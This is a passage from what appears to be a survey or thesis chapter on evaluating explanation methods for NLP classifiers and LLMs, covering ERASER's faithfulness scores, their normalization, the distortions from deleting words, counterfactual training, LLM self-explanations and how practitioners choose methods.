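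Erasure tests can also give low scores to the words people choose as rationales. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* calculated ERASER's two faithfulness scores for human rationales in six datasets, four of them from ERASER. With RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four types of classifier, comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5. On five of the datasets, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler models such as logistic regression or a random forest.

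Sometimes the annotator was at fault. For the FEVER claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, the human rationale left out the album's title. In other cases the classifier was at fault. In one e-SNLI pair, a man sits on a couch in one sentence and is lying down in the other. The annotator marked the contradiction, but the classifier apparently had not learned that "sits" and "lying" conflict. In both examples, keeping only the rationale lowered the probability of the predicted class by more than 0.99.

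The scores also depend on what the classifier predicts for an empty text. Let $m(\varnothing)_j$ be the probability it gives to class $j$ when there are no words at all. The paper calls the difference from the full text the null difference:

$$N = m(x)_j - m(\varnothing)_j$$

It then rescales both scores by this difference. Apart from limiting the results to between 0 and 1, the formulas amount to

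$$\text{normalized comprehensiveness} = \frac{m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j}{N}, \qquad \text{normalized sufficiency} = \frac{m(r)_j - m(\varnothing)_j}{N}$$

Higher is now better for both. Zhao and Aletras later used the same correction for their soft scores.

One of the paper's examples comes from WikiAttack, a dataset of Wikipedia comments in which annotators marked personal attacks. The comment "makes sense . have a good one ." contains no attack, so its human rationale is empty. The classifier predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, with a probability only 0.029 lower than for the full comment. By ERASER's formula, the empty rationale has a sufficiency of 0.029, which is almost perfect. With normalization, the numerator is zero because $r$ is the empty text, and the score is 0/0.029 = 0.

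The normalization can reverse the order of two methods' average scores, even though it can't reverse their order on any single text, where it divides every method's score by the same number. Suppose the null difference is 0.8 for one text and 0.1 for another. Method A has comprehensiveness scores of 0.40 and 0.02, and method B has 0.30 and 0.08, so A has the higher average, 0.21 to 0.19. After normalization, A's scores are 0.5 and 0.2 and B's are 0.375 and 0.8, so B has the higher average, 0.59 to 0.35.

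The correction does not remove the damage, because an empty text is itself out-of-distribution. To show how much the damage matters for human rationales, the paper also reports results for RoBERTa trained on the rationales alone. Its accuracy on rationales rose on four of the six datasets, with a significant gain on e-SNLI. This suggests that the e-SNLI rationales contained more useful information than the original classifier could extract from such fragments. But annotators marked close to 40% of the words when one sentence implied the other and only 16% in neutral pairs, so the retrained classifier could have learned to guess the label partly from the rationale's length.

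### The best and worst possible scores

A low score may also mean that no explanation could have scored much higher. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two linear models of four features. Both output 1 when all the features are present. The features contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. An explanation that lists these contributions is exactly right for either model. Removing the features one by one, starting with the most important, lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. The average for the second model is 0.90. The second explanation scores higher only because its model relies on fewer features.

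In trained classifiers the limits differ even more. For short Yelp reviews, the best possible comprehensiveness averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for one BERT classifier. Edin and colleagues therefore search for the orderings of the words that give the lowest and highest AOPC, and rescale the score between them:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

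They tried this with twelve classifiers and eight explanation methods, including attention and LIME. Normalization often changed which classifier seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the order of the methods for each classifier. The rank correlation between the original and normalized orders was between 0.81 and 0.99 for the methods, depending on the dataset and the test, but as low as 0.25 for the classifiers.

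ERASER compares its soft-scoring methods on the same classifier, so most of its rank reversals would probably remain after this kind of normalization. Normalization also would not remove the damage from deleting words, because the search for the limits runs an ordinary classifier on incomplete texts too.

### Training on incomplete texts from the start

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject the usual reason for worrying about damage from deleting words. They argue that when a particular trained classifier's probability falls after words are removed, the removal is clearly the cause, and that asking how it would have reacted if it had been trained on text with missing words is asking about a different classifier.

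One objection to deleting words is that the model's output on the altered text depends on things people don't expect an explanation to reflect. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. The altered input is the same for every word, and it never appeared in the training data. The classifier's output therefore depends largely on its starting weights, the random seed and the training settings, and so does any score calculated from that output.

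Hase and colleagues propose counterfactual training, which adds a copy of each text to the training batch with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points. Unlike ROAR, this method tests explanations on the same classifier that makes the predictions.

They then scored LIME, Integrated Gradients and several search methods on BERT classifiers with and without this training. The table shows LIME's score first and Integrated Gradients' score second, in percentage points. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

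| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual training | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 / 34.0 | 75.3 / 43.2 | 20.0 / 43.8 | 27.1 / 32.9 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 / 16.8 | 36.3 / 12.2 | 2.2 / 20.8 | −1.6 / 9.1 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 / 26.5 | 34.0 / 20.9 | −16.1 / 1.2 | −14.9 / −3.0 |
| FEVER | 33.9 / 17.8 | 22.1 / 13.7 | −0.2 / 9.7 | 0.4 / 5.0 |
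| MultiRC | 39.8 / 15.5 | 28.6 / 11.8 | −5.2 / 13.2 | −5.9 / 4.7 |

LIME wins all 20 comparisons, but counterfactual training shrinks its lead every time. The average lead falls from 29.0 to 18.9 points on comprehensiveness and from 17.6 to 8.7 on sufficiency. For this pair of methods, unfamiliar inputs seem to have exaggerated a real difference. LIME may still have had some advantage because it removed words the same way the tests did.

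Other methods did change order. On SNLI, LIME's sufficiency was 13 points worse than Taylor search's, which uses gradients to look directly for a good rationale. After counterfactual training, LIME was slightly better, scoring 27.1 against Taylor search's 28.0 (lower is better). The simple gradient did much worse than the other methods, and the comparison did not include attention weights.

Madsen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a wider range of masking. They masked a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in half of each training batch and left the other half intact. This did not lower accuracy on complete texts in any of 16 datasets. When every token was masked, the classifiers with masked training did at least as well as always guessing the most common class, as a classifier should, while those with ordinary training did worse.

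Their faithfulness test masks the top-ranked tokens in steps, recalculates the scores after each step, and measures how much faster performance falls than with random masking. These are some of the results on SST-2, where higher is better:

| Method | Scores with a sign | Scores without a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Input times gradient | −3.7 | 7.1 |
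| Simple gradient, L2 | – | 12.2 |

Occlusion scores best in both columns, which Madsen and colleagues expected because the classifier has learned to handle the masks that occlusion uses. But most of its lead depends on the sign, which marks words that count against a class. Without signs, occlusion is only 2.9 points ahead of Integrated Gradients.

Attention may also score low on comprehensiveness in ERASER because its weights cannot be negative, so they can't show that a word counts against the predicted class. Deleting such a word would raise the probability of that class and lower the comprehensiveness score. This is a limitation of attention as an explanation, and it would remain even if the classifier were accustomed to incomplete texts.

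*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further and defines an explanation as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of altering the input and the model was trained on, or explicitly regularized for, inputs altered in that way. By this definition, deletion tests on an ordinary classifier cannot establish that an explanation is faithful.

The definition doesn't much help someone auditing a classifier already in use, because further training would change the classifier. *ICE* makes this objection to F-Fidelity, a 2025 test that fine-tunes the model on altered inputs before scoring its explanations. An auditor who can't retrain the classifier can still change how the test removes words.

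### Different ways to remove a word

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing the same random words from texts given to ordinary classifiers. Accuracy was highest when they used a mask token or stopped the network from attending to the removed words. Accuracy with deletion, the method ERASER uses, was up to 4.7 points lower than with the better of these two methods for RoBERTa on SST-2.

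The choice between deleting and masking words doesn't always matter. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) found in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* that the two methods gave similar sufficiency scores for human rationales on four small Transformers. This is somewhat reassuring, although both kinds of input differ from what an ordinary classifier is trained on and could distort its predictions in the same way.

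In comparisons between methods, though, the choice can determine which one ranks first. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) scored three methods on a BERT classifier for SST-2. Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn. Marg fills the gap with words to which BERT gives a high probability and averages the classifier's predictions. HEDGE divides the sentence into smaller and smaller spans and scores each one by replacing the rest of the sentence with padding. Higher scores in the table are better.

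| What the test does | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the important words | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces them with words BERT suggests | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Pads the unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it. Ju and colleagues conclude that such tests measure how similar two methods are, not faithfulness. The third test is weaker evidence for this because it alters the unimportant words, which makes it closer to sufficiency than to comprehensiveness. The first two tests differ only in how they remove the important words, and this difference changes which method scores best, although Marg leads by only 0.013 on the second.

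*ICE* reports a much larger change. It compares deletion with infilling, which puts words from other texts into the gaps. In its example, the classifier labels "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" positive with a probability of 0.78. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72 if the other words are deleted and 0.61 if the gaps are filled. The empty text gives 0.50, so the full text adds 0.28. The two words alone add 0.22 with deletion and 0.11 with infilling, which makes the normalized sufficiency 0.79 and 0.39, respectively.

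In the paper's tests of the language model Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention's rationales retained more of the prediction than random words did 86.4% of the time when words were deleted, and the gradient's did so 83.7% of the time. With infilling, attention's rate fell to 42.6%, while the gradient's was 83.4%. The model and the explanations were the same, so the change in how words were removed reversed the methods' order. The result doesn't show which order is right, since the words borrowed for infilling can also add misleading evidence.

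### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

The scores depend so heavily on incomplete texts that a developer can raise them without improving anything. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2024) presents a wrapper that does this. Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

The wrapper contains a second classifier, the case detector, which labels each input as a complete text, a rationale alone, or a text with its rationale removed. It passes complete texts to the original classifier, so their predictions and explanations stay nearly the same. For a rationale alone, it sets the probability of the relevant class to 1, and for a text without its rationale, it sets that probability to 0.

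In their illustration, a classifier gives "I like this movie. The acting is great." a 0.7 probability of being positive. Removing the rationale leaves "I this movie. The", which gets 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper detects the fragment and returns 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest value possible for this text.

Hsia and colleagues tested the wrapper on five of ERASER's datasets, using the top 10% of tokens as the rationale. On Movie Reviews, the F1 score for the task stayed at 92.4, while comprehensiveness rose sharply:

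| Method | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |

Sufficiency hardly changed on these reviews because the classifier was already confident when it read only the rationale. On BoolQ, sufficiency improved by 0.20 on average. On MultiRC, random highlights with the wrapper had a comprehensiveness of 0.75, compared with 0.31 for LIME without the wrapper.

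Comparing scores across classifiers is therefore unreliable. Two systems can give the same predictions and highlights for nearly every ordinary text, yet one scores 0.18 and the other 0.89. This undermines any claim, based on these scores, to have trained a more explainable model.

The experiment shows much less about comparisons like ERASER's, which test methods on one fixed classifier. In the table, the change in first place from LIME without the wrapper to attention with it is not a rank reversal of the kind found in ERASER, because Hsia and colleagues trained a separate detector for each method. Each score in the last column therefore comes from a different system and depends partly on how accurate its detector was. Nobody trained ERASER's classifiers to recognise incomplete texts. Still, the wrapper supports Hase and colleagues' argument about random seeds, because it proves that a classifier's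 behaviour on complete texts puts almost no limit on its behaviour on incomplete ones.

Training a model on masked texts does not prevent every kind of manipulation. Hsia and colleagues also manipulated the results of EVAL-X, a separate evaluator model that learns from randomly masked texts and then predicts the label from the rationale alone. Their method highlighted the words in the review that were most typical, in the training data, of the class the classifier predicted, and it used no other information about the classifier. With only ten highlighted words, EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time, which was enough to pass.

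### Which of ERASER's reversals could be artefacts

Deleting words cannot explain attention's lead on human agreement, because AUPRC is computed without running the classifier on altered text. Tied scores may explain the lead on the two longest datasets, but they are a separate problem from deletion. Deletion also can't explain why some hard-selection models rank in opposite orders on IOU F1 and token F1, which are also computed without altering the text.

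Agreement with people is not evidence of faithfulness. Ju and colleagues trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a document and then blanked out the questions. The model gave the same answer 64% of the time. A person would normally mark words related to the question, but the model often seems not to have needed the question. This experiment also alters the inputs, but the damage is unlikely to explain why an answer stays the same.

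AUPRC does not involve deleting words, so when it disagrees with a faithfulness test, only the faithfulness ranking can be an artefact of deletion. Deletion seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between attention and LIME. LIME scored better than attention on both faithfulness tests on every dataset, and it still scored better than Integrated Gradients after counterfactual training. But none of the experiments with classifiers trained on incomplete texts included attention, so its low comprehensiveness could still be partly due to the damage deletion does to the text.

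The ranking of attention against the gradient is much less certain. All five reversals between comprehensiveness and sufficiency involve these two methods, and their sufficiency scores differ very little. The two tests also damage the text to different degrees. At ERASER's five lengths, comprehensiveness leaves at least half of the words, while sufficiency leaves at most half and sometimes only 1%. Infilling alone reversed the order of the same two methods on Llama 3.2, so these five reversals are the most likely to be artefacts.

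## Whether the reordering persists in large language models and other tasks

ERASER's soft-scoring results come from seven small classifiers that feed BERT or GloVe vectors into an LSTM. Large language models (LLMs) differ in two ways that matter for the tests. An LLM can write a whole paragraph, so there may be no predicted class with a probability to track. It can also write out which parts of the input supposedly mattered, and none of ERASER's soft-scoring methods produces that kind of rationale.

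### Erasure tests for generated text

Suppose a user gives an LLM a list of facts about a person and the model writes a short biography. Explaining one sentence of the biography means finding the facts it depends on. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, test such explanations by running the model again on part of the prompt. Let $x$ be the prompt, $x_S$ the prompt sentences that an explanation selects, and $y_T$ the output sentence to explain. If $\mathcal{F}$ measures how well a new output retains $y_T$, then

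$$S = \mathcal{F}(\text{LLM}(x_S), y_T), \qquad C = \mathcal{F}(\text{LLM}(x \setminus x_S), y_T), \qquad \text{Gap} = S - C$$

They call $S$ generative sufficiency and $C$ generative comprehensiveness. The names come from ERASER, but the directions are reversed. Higher sufficiency and lower comprehensiveness are better here, because the scores measure what the output keeps instead of what it loses. If $\mathcal{F}_0$ is the retention with the full prompt, ERASER's versions would be $\mathcal{F}_0 - S$ and $\mathcal{F}_0 - C$. The gap therefore equals ERASER's comprehensiveness minus its sufficiency. Comparing numbers across papers without checking the direction could reverse the ranking of methods.

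Rezaee and colleagues measure retention in three ways:

- **Entailment**: a second model judges whether the new text implies the original sentence.
- **Cosine similarity**: an embedding model finds the new sentence closest in meaning to the original one.
- **Log-likelihood**: the LLM's probability for the original sentence given the shortened prompt, scaled so that an empty prompt scores 0 and the full prompt 1.

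The table gives the gap for Gemma-2 (9 billion parameters) writing biographies from lists of facts in the WikiBio dataset. String matching selects the facts whose wording resembles the sentence, without using the model.

| Source of the explanation | Entailment | Cosine similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 itself | **0.289** | −0.065 | 0.014 |
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.250 | **0.298** | 0.421 |
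| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.240 | 0.037 | 0.225 |
| Rezaee and colleagues' own method | 0.228 | 0.023 | 0.204 |
| String matching | 0.180 | 0.247 | **0.725** |
| Random selection | −0.283 | −0.152 | −0.130 |

When two more LLMs are included as explainers, Gemma-2's explanation of its own output ranks first of eight under entailment and sixth under cosine similarity. Rezaee and colleagues write that their method beats self-explanations under entailment, which is true for Llama 3.1 (0.108 against 0.066) but not for Gemma-2.

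They treat entailment as the gold standard, but their formula ignores the judging model's "neutral" class. Suppose that model gives a new text raw scores of 1 for entailment, −1 for contradiction and 5 for neutral. It then assigns almost all of its probability to neutral, yet retention is $e^1/(e^1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.88$. This may partly explain why comprehensiveness stays high whatever one removes, which Rezaee and colleagues attribute to facts that the model remembers from training.

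Combining the two tests into a single gap also hides how differently they rank the explainers. Under entailment, LIME ranks first on Gemma-2 for sufficiency (0.839, higher is better) but sixth for comprehensiveness (0.589, lower is better), while Gemma-2's own selections rank sixth for sufficiency (0.714) and first for comprehensiveness (0.425). Without random selection, the two tests put 15 of the 21 pairs of explainers in opposite orders, compared with 5 of 21 in ERASER.

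Differences in the number of selected sentences probably don't cause the reordering. Each method keeps every sentence with a positive score, so some select more than others, but a longer selection would normally improve both scores. This rule does make the attention results nearly useless. Attention weights are always positive, so attention-based methods should select the whole prompt, and removing it leaves nothing. That would fit the comprehensiveness of 0.859 that both attention-based methods get on Gemma-2, the worst of any method.

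### A model's own rationale against computed scores

Some researchers ask an LLM to classify a text and then to name the words that mattered. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compares these answers with attention and two gradient methods on Mistral, Llama 2 and Llama 3, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The datasets were e-SNLI, FEVER and MedicalBios, which contains 100 biographies that the model sorts by medical occupation. Each rationale had as many words as the annotators had marked.

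For Llama 3, the table shows agreement with the annotators as token F1 multiplied by 100. The first number is for the original model, and the second is for the model after fine-tuning on the task.

| Source of the rationale | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 43.1 / 30.0 | 28.8 / 32.6 | **60.0 / 59.8** |
| Attention | 28.7 / 28.6 | 33.9 / 34.8 | 26.5 / 29.6 |
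| Simple gradient | 41.4 / 44.6 | 34.3 / 35.6 | 39.7 / 41.7 |
| Input times gradient | **44.6 / 49.2** | **35.3 / 36.3** | 45.6 / 46.7 |
| Random words | 26.5 | 33.9 | 22.0 |

Across the three open models, the model's own rationale agreed best with people in four of nine cases before fine-tuning and in two of nine afterwards. On FEVER, it always agreed with people less than random words did. For a claim that the Lincoln–Douglas debates happened in Alton, Illinois, the annotators marked the place and date, while Mistral named "Lincoln", "Douglas", "Illinois" and "debates". GPT-4 Turbo did better, scoring 43.2 on FEVER and showing the highest agreement on every dataset before fine-tuning.

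Attention no longer agrees best with people, and is the worst of the three computed methods in 16 of 18 comparisons. But e-SNLI and FEVER are the two datasets on which attention did not lead in ERASER, so only MedicalBios tests the finding on a dataset outside ERASER.

To measure faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues masked the selected words and checked whether the prediction changed. They conclude that the computed scores are more faithful than the models' own rationales. If that holds on MedicalBios, the ranking there reverses as it did in ERASER. The models' own rationales would take the place of attention, agreeing best with people but being less faithful than the computed scores.

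The masking test works poorly on an inaccurate classifier. Before fine-tuning, the open models were close to chance on e-SNLI and FEVER, and a model that gives nearly every text the same label will rarely change its answer, whichever words one masks. Fayyaz and colleagues think this explains some earlier inconclusive results. One such result may be from a 2023 experiment with ChatGPT on film-review sentences, where no method stood out on faithfulness, as Brandl and Eberle (2024) describe in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. Low accuracy probably doesn't explain that result, though, because models usually classify those sentences very well.

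Brandl and Eberle reach the opposite conclusion from Fayyaz and colleagues. They tested Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on film-review sentences, news articles about forced labour, and climate claims. They compared the models' own rationales with scores from input times gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. The models' own rationales were faithful, while the computed scores tended to highlight structural and formatting tokens.

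Both results could be right. A prompt's formatting may influence an LLM because it separates the instructions from the text, even though it doesn't distinguish a good review from a bad one. The studies also used different examples, since Brandl and Eberle evaluated faithfulness only on correct predictions, whereas Fayyaz and colleagues included wrong ones. When a model is wrong, the words that sound like good reasons are less likely to be the words it relied on, so leaving these cases out may make self-explanations look more faithful than they are. No experiment has varied the examples, the methods and the fine-tuning separately.

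*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) raises a further doubt about self-explanations in newer models. It tests models on deciding whether two records describe the same thing. A model can explain its decision by naming the important features, or by proposing a change to the records that would reverse the decision. For ChatGPT-5 and especially Llama 3.1, the two kinds of explanation seldom identified the same features. Claude 4.6 was more consistent, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that either of its explanations is faithful.

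### When annotators disagree

All the comparisons with people so far assume that each text has one correct human rationale. That assumption is weakest in hate-speech detection, where annotators often disagree about the label too. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used HateXplain, which has 20,000 English posts with three annotators each, and HateBRXplain, which has 7,000 Portuguese comments with two each. Agreement on the rationales was 0.49 for HateXplain and 0.62 for HateBRXplain, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa.

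One of their examples shows how much the method of combining annotations can affect the ranking of models. Three people marked six, eight and five words of the same post. Six words were marked by at least two people, and nine by at least one. One model highlighted exactly those six words, and another highlighted exactly those nine. Against the six, the first model has a token F1 of 1 and the second 0.80. Against the nine, the scores swap, so the ranking reverses even though the formula and the annotations are the same.

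Muscato and colleagues compared ways of training BERT models to match human rationales, and used the models' attention weights as explanations. Masked rationale prediction (MRP) trains a model to predict hidden parts of the human rationales before fine-tuning it on the labels. Supervised rational attention (SRA) trains on the labels and rationales together. The table compares both schemes in their original form, with majority-vote rationales. The "soft" scores use Zhao and Aletras's method, which erases each token in proportion to its weight, but here lower soft sufficiency is better.

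| Test | MRP, English | SRA, English | MRP, Portuguese | SRA, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOU F1 (higher is better) | 0.141 | **0.539** | 0.447 | **0.716** |
| Token F1 (higher) | 0.504 | **0.651** | 0.552 | **0.745** |
| AUPRC (higher) | 0.745 | **0.753** | 0.607 | **0.831** |
| Comprehensiveness (higher) | **0.479** | 0.417 | 0.158 | **0.454** |
| Sufficiency (lower) | 0.067 | **−0.013** | 0.046 | **−0.036** |
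| Soft comprehensiveness (higher) | **0.652** | 0.442 | 0.123 | **0.430** |
| Soft sufficiency (lower) | **0.145** | 0.283 | 0.284 | **0.108** |

On the English posts, SRA agrees better with people and MRP has better comprehensiveness, much as attention and LIME each did better on different tests in ERASER. The better model also depends on whether sufficiency is measured with the hard or soft version. On the Portuguese comments, SRA does better on every test. The annotators agreed more on those comments, but two datasets are not enough to establish that this is the reason. The schemes also produce different classifiers, and Muscato and colleagues used only one random seed, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of methods on one fixed model.

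Muscato and colleagues also found a strong negative correlation between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Because high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both good, this correlation means that the two tests tend to favour the same models, although the study describes it as a trade-off.

### Sufficiency and learning from rationales

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp and colleagues tested whether a classifier learns more in training from a human rationale that is sufficient for its prediction. They used BERT, ModernBERT (a 2024 successor), Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M on six datasets covering sentiment, argument detection, hate speech, e-SNLI and two grammatical tasks. They trained each model with and without an extra objective that pushes its attention towards the human rationale, then divided the F1 score with the objective by the score without it. They also trained the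 models to identify the rationale's words.

Good sufficiency did not predict a gain from the extra objective or easily identifiable rationales. The gains were inconsistent, although BERT benefited when the test texts came from a different domain.

The researchers conclude that sufficiency captures the influence of the text outside the rationale. This follows from the complement identity, by which a rationale's sufficiency equals the comprehensiveness of the remaining text. In one film-review sentence, the classifier was more confident when given only the words "the greatest family-oriented" than when given the whole sentence, because the other words pushed the prediction the other way. Overall, sufficiency was positive for BERT and negative for ModernBERT, even though both were tested on the same human rationales. A method that reproduced those rationales exactly would therefore score better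 on one model than on the other.

### Words, pairs and spans on one scale

Highlighting single words is a poor fit for tasks where the answer depends on how two texts relate. In fact-checking, for example, a useful explanation may need to show that "the most populous county in the USA" in a claim corresponds to "Los Angeles County" in the evidence. Sun compares three forms of explanation on SNLI and FEVER: single tokens, pairs of tokens, and pairs of longer spans. Each form is tested with Shapley values, attention and Integrated Gradients. Across both datasets and two models, BERT and BART, this gives 12 comparisons.

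A pair of spans contains more words than a single token, so Sun counts the distinct tokens in the top span pairs and gives the other forms the same number of tokens. Comprehensiveness is the share of erasures that change the predicted class, and sufficiency is the share that preserve it, so higher is better for both here.

Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in seven of the 12 comparisons and token pairs in the other five. Span pairs never had the best comprehensiveness, but they had the best sufficiency in seven comparisons. Sun attributes this to the connecting words in spans, which make them coherent but contribute little to the prediction. Span and token pairs also agreed better with people than single tokens, which often did worse than random. This test of agreement favours pairs, because the human standard consisted of words from pairs that annotators had linked.

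One of Sun's results conflicts with ERASER's. In Sun's tests, attention gave the best comprehensiveness among single-token explanations for BERT, but it came last on all seven ERASER datasets. The difference could arise because Sun masks words instead of deleting them, counts changed predictions, or compares attention with different methods.

Another experiment in the thesis asks five language models a question whose answer shows whether it came from the prompt. If the prompt gives "Accra" as the answer and the model would otherwise say "Havana", a reply of "Accra" must come from the prompt, so a good explanation should highlight that word. Gradient-based methods did this poorly, and Sun notes that highlights can score well on faithfulness and still fail this test. The results of all the methods also depended on where the relevant text appeared in the prompt.

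### Preferences for certain words and positions

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, isolated such preferences by training classifiers on randomly labelled sequences, so that there was nothing to learn. Each sequence had 20 tokens, such as a random string of full stops and commas. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT with ten random seeds each and recorded which token each of six methods ranked first. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP, and the simple gradient and Integrated Gradients, each with and without multiplication by the input.

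A method with no positional preference would place its top token at each position about equally often. On ModernBERT, the simple gradient strongly favoured the start of the text. The top tokens from Integrated Gradients were spread more evenly but fell on full stops more often than on commas. These patterns were too consistent across seeds to be chance, and the newer model was not generally less biased. The method that differed most from the others was also the most biased, both on the artificial data and on a real task, detecting causal relations.

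An explanation method's preference for certain positions in the text could produce a reversal like ERASER's. If annotators mostly mark a review's closing verdict, a method that favours the end of the text will score higher on AUPRC without being any more faithful, and it would score lower on a dataset with the evidence at the start. Nobody has checked how much of attention's AUPRC in ERASER comes from such a preference. The preferences may also come partly from the classifiers, because even a classifier trained on random labels can respond more strongly to some positions than to others.

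This study's formulas for sufficiency and comprehensiveness match ERASER's, but the accompanying descriptions of the two are swapped, so the formulas are the ones to rely on.

### What carries over to large models

The ranking of explanation methods also depends on the test in LLMs. The clearest case is Gemma-2, where sufficiency and comprehensiveness ranked most pairs of methods in opposite orders on the same outputs. In related work on written reasoning, Sun found that training three medium-sized models to score better on one faithfulness measure often failed to improve their scores on others.

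LIME's good record on faithfulness has also continued so far. In Rezaee and colleagues' main comparison, it had the largest or second-largest gap on both models under all three measures of retention. As in ERASER, its similarity to the tests may have helped.

People who apply the specific result for attention to LLMs are mostly assuming that it holds there. Fayyaz and colleagues found that attention did not lead the other methods in agreement with people, and the rule for selecting sentences prevented a fair test of its comprehensiveness on Gemma-2. Repeating ERASER's comparison would require measuring both human agreement and comprehensiveness for attention, a gradient method and LIME on the same LLM, which none of these studies does. The open models in these studies have at most 12 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't obtain attention weights or gradients from closed models, so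 they can test only self-explanations and methods that change the prompt.

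## Choosing an explanation method for a task

Developers can't rely on a published ranking to choose an explanation method for a new model, because the order has changed with the test, the classifier and the data. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, found the same problem with methods for images, text and graphs. Researchers would show that a method worked in a simple setting, later experiments would cast doubt on it, and the evaluations would then conflict so much that nobody could say which version suited a practical task. Chaszczewicz concludes that none of these methods is reliable for every task. Developers can still choose a method for a particular task by first deciding what the explanation is for.

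### How practitioners choose

Few people seem to choose this way. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. Most of them looked only at the top five to ten features. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable.

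In a second study, 25 researchers and engineers saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction. The predictions came from a neural network that estimated a criminal defendant's risk score from seven features. When the two explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP, a sampling method based on Shapley values, 66.7% of the time and input times gradient 7.0% of the time. In about a third of their reasons, participants cited a method's theory or how recent it was. In another third, they said one explanation matched intuition better, and in 23% they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

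None of these reasons is evidence about the model being explained. Intuition is an especially poor guide for finding faults. In the newsgroup example, someone relying on it would have favoured "God" and "belief" over "Posting" and "Host", even though "Posting" and "Host" were the words that exposed the problem.

Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two used a measure such as fidelity.

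A newer survey suggests that little has changed. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. The most common reasons for choosing a method were that it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) and that it was popular (47.1%), while 29.4% cited rigorous research. Only 35.3% had checked their explanations with quantitative measures, and 44.1% said they didn't know how to check quality. Both surveys had small samples that may not be typical, but their results are similar.

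### From the use to the test

If a test should check what an explanation claims, as Shanklin and colleagues argue, a developer can work through these steps:

1. Write down who will read the explanation and what they will do with it.
2. State in one sentence what the highlighted words are supposed to show.
3. Pick a test that would give a bad score if that sentence were false.
4. Before running anything, fix how to remove words, which rationale lengths to try, and how large a difference would matter.
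5. Compare the available methods, along with random scores, on the model and the kind of text that people will actually use.

The methods available for the last step depend on how much access the developer has to the model. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) pairs types of method with types of reader, but only as a starting point.

Some evidence suggests that the first step matters. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts to rate the importance of twelve criteria, from 1 to 5, for several uses of an explanation. One criterion was completeness, meaning that the explanation covers everything the AI uses or helps people understand many of its recommendations. The experts ranked it third for auditing a model (4.37) and last for supporting a decision (3.11). Thirty-two crowd workers with investment experience also ranked it third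 for auditing, but tenth for decisions.

Faithfulness had the highest average rating in both groups, and translucence was close behind. Translucence means that an explanation makes its own limitations clear, which none of ERASER's tests measures.

The experts' ratings did not differ significantly between applications such as hiring and medical diagnosis. But each expert considered only one of five applications, so each application had only about seven experts, and the survey could easily have missed a difference. The ratings are also opinions about imagined situations, and people who used the explanations might have different needs.

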